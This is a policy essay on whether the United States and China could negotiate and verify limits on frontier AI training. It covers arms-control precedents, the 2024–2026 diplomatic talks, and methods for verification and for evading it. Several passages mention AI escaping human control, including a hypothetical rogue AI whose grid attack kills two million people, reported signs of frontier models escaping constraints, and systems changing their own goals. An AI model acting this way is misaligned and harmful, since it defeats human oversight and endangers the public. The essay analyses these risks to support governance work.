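Jeremie Harris and his brother Edouard expect a deadly AI accident, an "AI Chernobyl", to frighten Trump and Xi into negotiating. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents. But they took until 1994 to adopt one on the safety of nuclear power stations. That convention relied mainly on members reviewing one another's reports.

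Less than two years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, talks on freezing the number of missiles failed because the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. A crisis can make leaders willing to negotiate, but they may still lack a working method of inspection. Jeremie Harris says that the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm that China has stopped, so after an accident next year, both leaders might be ready for a deal that neither could check. A crisis can also end restraint, as the Berlin crisis did in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing.

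By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could limit missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think that changes in the rockets mattered too. In 1962 American intelligence found that the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and used separate sites. This change is encouraging for AI because governments could similarly require companies to build data centres in ways that make permitted work easier to recognise.

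Negotiators have also found ways to make inspections less revealing. In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later decided they couldn't accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. In the second round they proposed access to a single production site. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the risk acceptable.

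New leaders who were willing to question their generals also helped. Mikhail Gorbachev's government concluded that the Soviet military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, not secrets that mattered in a war. In the worked example, this is like discovering, without any new technology, that inspections cost 6*p* rather than 12*p*.

Rivals may also cooperate to hold back other countries. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both feared such challenges could make war between them more likely. That gives governments without nuclear weapons or frontier AI some reason to be wary when two great powers agree.

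### Which causes pledges avoid

| Cause of delay | Do voluntary pledges avoid it? | Could better verification remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wants to stay ahead | No | Only if both sides would rather stop |
| Inspectors see too much | Only if nobody inspects | Yes |
| Permitted and forbidden work look alike | No | In part |
| One state can block the rest | Yes | No |
| Legislatures can refuse | Yes | In part, by reassuring some opponents |
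| The technology moves on | Mostly | No |
| A lasting deal is worth holding out for | Mostly | No |

Pledges avoid vetoes and ratification because nobody else has to agree to them, so the White House accord could go ahead without Microsoft. Companies also have little reason to argue for months over terms they can change whenever the technology or their interests change. But pledges have these advantages largely because they hardly bind anyone. If pledges set permanent limits with heavy penalties, companies would probably bargain over them as hard as governments do over treaties.

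Secrecy and competition affect both treaties and voluntary pledges. Letting outsiders inspect AI work may expose a government's military secrets or a developer's trade secrets, and companies in the lead are as reluctant to stop development as leading countries are. A pledge can avoid exposing secrets by not requiring serious inspection, but then outsiders can't tell whether companies are keeping it.

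Better verification would help most where governments want a treaty but can't check compliance safely. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could learn whether a government was complying and nothing else, rivals would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because both would save the cost of the race. That reasoning fits battleships, which cost a great deal and earn nothing, better than it fits frontier models, which bring in billions of dollars. A government that stops its companies from training the next model gives up income as well as a possible military advantage, and even perfect inspections would not compensate it for that loss.

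## Whether the United States and China could agree and check each other

American and Chinese leaders have agreed that people must control the use of nuclear weapons and that each government should tell the other about serious AI accidents. Neither promise limits which AI models a company may train. Whether the two governments could agree on such a limit depends on what has held them back so far and on whether each could catch the other cheating.

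### From Geneva to Mythos

Presidents Biden and Xi authorised talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, four people who attended said that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The delegation soon turned the conversation to export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, recalled in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* that his Chinese counterparts were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

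China's statement after the meeting gave export controls just as much prominence. It said that Chinese officials had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, and it called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The two accounts largely agree on what happened but explain it differently. American officials thought the Chinese were avoiding the subject, while the Chinese saw a government that was already denying them chips now proposing further limits. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally saw "a trap" in any American proposal to restrict a capability.

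Presidents Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Peru in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. News reports often describe it more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but it leaves armed forces free to use AI to analyse radar data or plan strikes. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found little interest.

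That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments quietly discussed an emergency channel. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that formal talks with China on governing AI had "almost no support" among American policymakers. Four months later, Trump agreed to hold such talks regularly.

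### The dialogue and the incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng chaired the first session in September, shortly before Xi came to Washington. China's commerce ministry said they held it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He meet often and can speak for their leaders, which is an advantage over the Geneva format. But the arrangement also ties AI safety to negotiations over tariffs and chip sales, so a dispute over either could delay progress on safety.

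Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them in private. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The White House named the new forum the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The difference in name is unimportant, but a similar mismatch over the word "incident" could make the channel useless, and neither side has published a definition. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super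 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must make its own companies report serious incidents before the two could use the channel. They would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on and employ technical staff to handle them. He expected one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into the other country's websites. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce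 fewer messages and expose fewer secrets than Triolo's, but it would give officials less practice.

The leaders set the next exchange for November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government seems to have announced a result.

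Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a phrase he had avoided until then. He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

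VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. In the published Chinese account, Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approved a machine's recommendation within seconds would arguably satisfy the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

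After two and a half years, the two governments have one written sentence about nuclear weapons, an oral understanding about other military operations, and a channel whose purpose they have not defined. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree to.

### What the Chinese government wants

In September, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel, but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

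In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Its announced aims include coordinating rules and sharing the technology with developing countries. According to the Russian agency Sputnik, a reporter at the September briefing spoke of such an organisation as recently founded, but its powers and membership are unclear. The reporter suggested that the dialogue with Washington reflected the narrower American approach, which is confined to safety and warnings. The reporter also asked whether China was changing its position, and Guo did not say that it was.

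Chinese officials object to AI groupings that leave China out. When asked on 16 November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, spokeswoman Mao Ning said nobody should form "closed, exclusive" circles, according to the business news outlet Yicai.

The suspicion that surfaced in Geneva has not gone away. A China Daily editorial of 12 November accused the United States of urging cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. Two Chinese ministries protested, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders discussed AI anyway, which suggests that China no longer requires relief from export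 controls before it will talk, though it may still require relief before it accepts limits.

Chinese writing about the danger itself has changed more. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In a comment quoted on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not government policy, but Chinese officials who call loss of control a theoretical worry, as their predecessors did in Geneva, would now be contradicting it.

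People can take the danger seriously and still oppose slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, prominent Chinese advisers rejected Amodei's and Altman's calls to slow AI development, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI had already begun to improve itself. The advisers were nevertheless open to working with the United States on safety.

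Gong's compulsory reports would supply what the incident channel lacks on the Chinese side, and Gao's exception overlaps with the limits on self-improving AI that Amodei wants. These advisers do not give similar support to a general cap on training compute.

### American doubts, and the case for a small deal

American sceptics expect China to use any talks to catch up. Center told WVIA that Chinese leaders might see American worries about safety as a chance to leave the problem to the United States while Chinese companies sold their models around the world. He conceded that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously.

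Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration should approach the talks with "clear-eyed expectations". The newspaper warned of a familiar pattern in which China wins concessions by saying it is behind. It cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks with President Obama on hacking as cases that Washington came to regret. The hacking case is less clear. After Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets, the security company FireEye counted far fewer Chinese break-ins, though the decline had begun a year before the agreement. American officials later accused China of resuming the hacking.

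A newer dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, sometimes with the safety protections stripped out, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them. Distillation is a problem for any treaty based on compute, because a developer could stay under the limit and still acquire abilities that someone else had spent far more to create. The problem is worst when only one country observes a cap, because if both did, there would be no larger new model to copy.

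The strongest pessimism comes from people who have negotiated arms control treaties. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed leading negotiators for a post titled *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Shapira, introducing the brothers on his podcast, summarised the post's conclusion as being that no treaty will happen if present conditions continue. Jeremie Harris's own objections include the lack of reliable verification and the need for a Senate vote. Verification is the more serious problem, because an executive agreement would avoid the Senate vote.

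In his example of the "AI Chernobyl" that might change the leaders' minds, a rogue AI cuts off power to 93 million people for a month, and two million die. Trump would then go directly to Xi and insist that China stop. The United States should have its means of enforcement ready beforehand, because nobody could build them during the emergency. This is good advice even if a smaller shock would be enough.

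Other analysts are more hopeful, mostly because they have more modest goals in mind. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest place to begin was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Center, too, thinks the two governments might cooperate on a few narrow dangers to national security. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri went further in a November Caixin commentary, arguing that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries could put such duties into national law without admitting foreign inspectors.

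Hardly anyone in either group expects a treaty soon. The groups disagree about whether smaller agreements are worth pursuing, which depends partly on whether those agreements could lead to limits that each country can check.

### Counting the chips

Two large studies from 2025 examined how governments could check an AI agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Ben Harack and colleagues, concluded that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would take substantial development work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identified six largely independent verification methods, three relying on hardware and three on people. It warned that many of the tools had not yet been built or stress-tested. Both studies therefore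 consider verification possible only after a serious effort, which agrees with Harris's view that the technology is not ready today.

The natural first step is to count advanced chips. Each government would declare how many it has and where they are. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample against the declaration and monitor the few factories that make new chips. The sample can be small. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

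Inspectors could do this with present methods, but they would catch only declared chips that were later moved. They would miss undeclared chips, and smugglers have already created a stock of those. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress in December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would need access to factories that the Chinese government guards closely.

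A trusted computer can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres, which is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai. Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by December 2025. But when members of Congress proposed mandatory location checks earlier that year, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained back doors. Chinese officials would probably accept such a feature only if their own engineers could examine it and chips used in the United States had it too.

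### Finding hidden data centres

Large numbers of chips use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images of their cooling equipment, building permits and other public records. Intelligence agencies have better images and can also watch power lines and fibre connections. This method works today for the largest sites and needs nobody's consent.

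How much it would miss depends on the treaty's limit. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used since 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a typical training run. It uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take 1,000 of these chips 29 days.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | H100 chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power for those chips | H100 chips needed to finish in a year |
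|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 8,000 |

A site using 140 megawatts needs as much electricity as a small city and would be hard to hide for long, but one using 1.4 megawatts could be an ordinary office or factory building. Given a year, a developer could complete the smallest run on ten servers in a basement, and newer chips would need even less power. The United States and China therefore couldn't rely on satellites to check compliance with a limit as low as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft seems to account for this, since it would require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s.

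A low compute limit protects better against dangerous models, but a high one is much easier to check. A government that doubts its rival's honesty may prefer a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to a stricter one because satellites can help enforce only the higher limit.

A government that cheated could also put chips underground, or next to an aluminium smelter whose use of hundreds of megawatts would help mask theirs. It could split a training run across many small sites. Volunteers and companies have trained modest models across several continents this way, though less efficiently than at a single site. Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that some Americans wonder whether China is using its stated interest in practical applications to conceal a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". If such a programme used tens of thousands of chips, its power supply would be the best clue.

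### Inspecting sites and training runs

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the racks, seal them and install cameras, much as nuclear inspectors do at a storage site. Training one large model requires groups of chips to exchange far more data with each other than answering customers' questions does. If the operator limited the connections between groups, inspectors could examine the cables to confirm the limit without reading the data.

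The physical checks would work now. A device that measures traffic between chips needs more development, because each government must trust that it reports accurately and leaks nothing else. These checks would also miss a training run divided among several sites, or small improvements to an existing model.

It is harder to establish what a particular training run did. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that later researchers have built on:

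1. While a model trains, the developer keeps a record of the data, the code and occasional copies of the model's weights.
2. The chips, or devices attached to them, independently log a digital fingerprint of the weights at unpredictable moments.
3. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and check that they arrive at the same weights.
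4. They compare the logged fingerprints with the developer's record, to make sure that the chips were not also training something else.

Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the run, so the amount of work is manageable. Each element exists in some form, but nobody has used the whole system on a frontier model. Chips produce tiny rounding differences when they repeat a calculation, which inspectors must be able to tell from cheating. The trusted computer would briefly hold a company's most valuable secrets. Inspectors would also have nothing to examine if the chips that did the forbidden work kept no log.

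Security features built into chips could provide the log, but they aren't yet strong enough for a treaty between rivals. In October 2025 researchers in the United States published TEE.fail, an attack on protections built into Intel, AMD and Nvidia products. By connecting equipment that cost less than $1,000 to a server's memory, they could forge the certificates that are supposed to prove a machine is running approved software. Manufacturers usually don't defend against physical attacks like this, because ordinary customers trust the data centre. An inspector couldn't trust it, because the government under inspection controls the building. Sealed enclosures that reveal tampering would help, but engineers still have to design ones that both countries accept.

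### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues rely as much on people as on hardware to reveal violations. A secret training run needs engineers, managers and builders, any of whom could report it. Suppose 200 people know about the run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%.

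Governments can encourage such reports now. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report dangers, and a treaty could oblige each member to protect employees who report to an international body. The treaty could also provide for private interviews with staff, and members could offer asylum to people who report. A defector described the Soviet biological weapons programme to Western governments, and American and British teams who visited Soviet sites in 1991 found evidence that supported his account.

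This protection would be uneven, however. An American engineer who went to a newspaper would risk their career, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state project could face a long prison sentence or worse. A 1% chance may be far too high an estimate for China, and American officials would find it hard to rely on this method. AI is also weakening it, because as agents do more of the programming and research, fewer people need to know what a project is for.

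None of these methods has to be close to perfect. In the worked example from the discussion of inspections, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter a government from cheating. Three independent methods, each with a 15% chance of detecting cheating, would together have a 39% chance. For this reason, researchers recommend using several imperfect checks rather than waiting for one that nobody can evade. The methods may not be fully independent, however, because a remote underground site would be hard for both satellites and inspectors to find. Deterrence would also require a higher chance of detection if a government had more to gain from cheating.

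### China's shortage of chips

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top laboratories openly say so, and that some doubt they will ever catch up. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. The gap affects what each government would gain from a limit and how easily each could check the other's compliance.

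Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 2. If a treaty limited each country to 2, the United States would give up 80% of its computing power and China would give up none. If both halved what they had, the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage, and Chinese leaders would probably resent the ratio as Japanese officers resented the one set by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A limit on the size of each training run, which most treaty drafts propose, falls between the two. Both countries could build equally large models, but the United States could still run far more copies of a model at once, an advantage that matters more as AI agents do more of the work.

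That compromise should appeal to a developer that fears it will never catch up, because it stops the leader from pulling further away. The leader keeps a large part of its advantage and no longer has to worry about being overtaken. A smaller stock of chips is also easier to monitor, because 8,000 missing chips are a larger share of it.

But the same gap gives American hawks a reason to refuse an agreement, since they think the United States is winning and should not settle. It also makes inspections uncomfortable for China. Khrushchev worried that inspectors would discover how weak the Soviet Union was, and Chinese officials may not want Americans to learn exactly how many good chips Chinese factories can make.

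The United States could offer to sell China chips in exchange for inspections, and might even require the chips to report their location. That offer may be becoming less attractive to China. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it may buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. Gulf News reported that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. The newest American restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but over time they also push production into Chinese factories, where foreign inspectors would find chips hardest to count. The United States would probably get better terms for such a trade soon than in five years.

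### A joint trial

The first signs of cooperation to watch for are modest. The two governments could publish what the November exchange produced, define what counts as an incident, and name the officials at each end of the channel. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where either could put the understanding on military AI in writing. A truthful Chinese report of an accident at a Chinese company would be stronger evidence than any of these, because it would cause the government some embarrassment.

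Verifying a limit on AI training is a technical problem, and the United States and China could test together whether it can be done before they agree on any limit. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear explosions. They signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but the Senate did not approve it for years, partly because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In the summer of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists then measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The treaty took effect in December 1990 with new inspection rules.

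For AI, engineers from both countries could set up a few hundred older chips in a third country, perhaps Singapore. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work while the other tried to find it, and then they would swap roles. Neither country would have to open a frontier laboratory or reveal a current model. The trial would give both governments a detection rate they had seen for themselves, instead of guesses about how well inspections work. It would not measure the chance of finding a secret site, which would still depend on satellites, spies and informers. If inspectors found most of the hidden runs, leaders could no longer give inadequate technology as their reason for refusing a limit, but if they found few, the Harris brothers would be right that the tools must come before the treaty.
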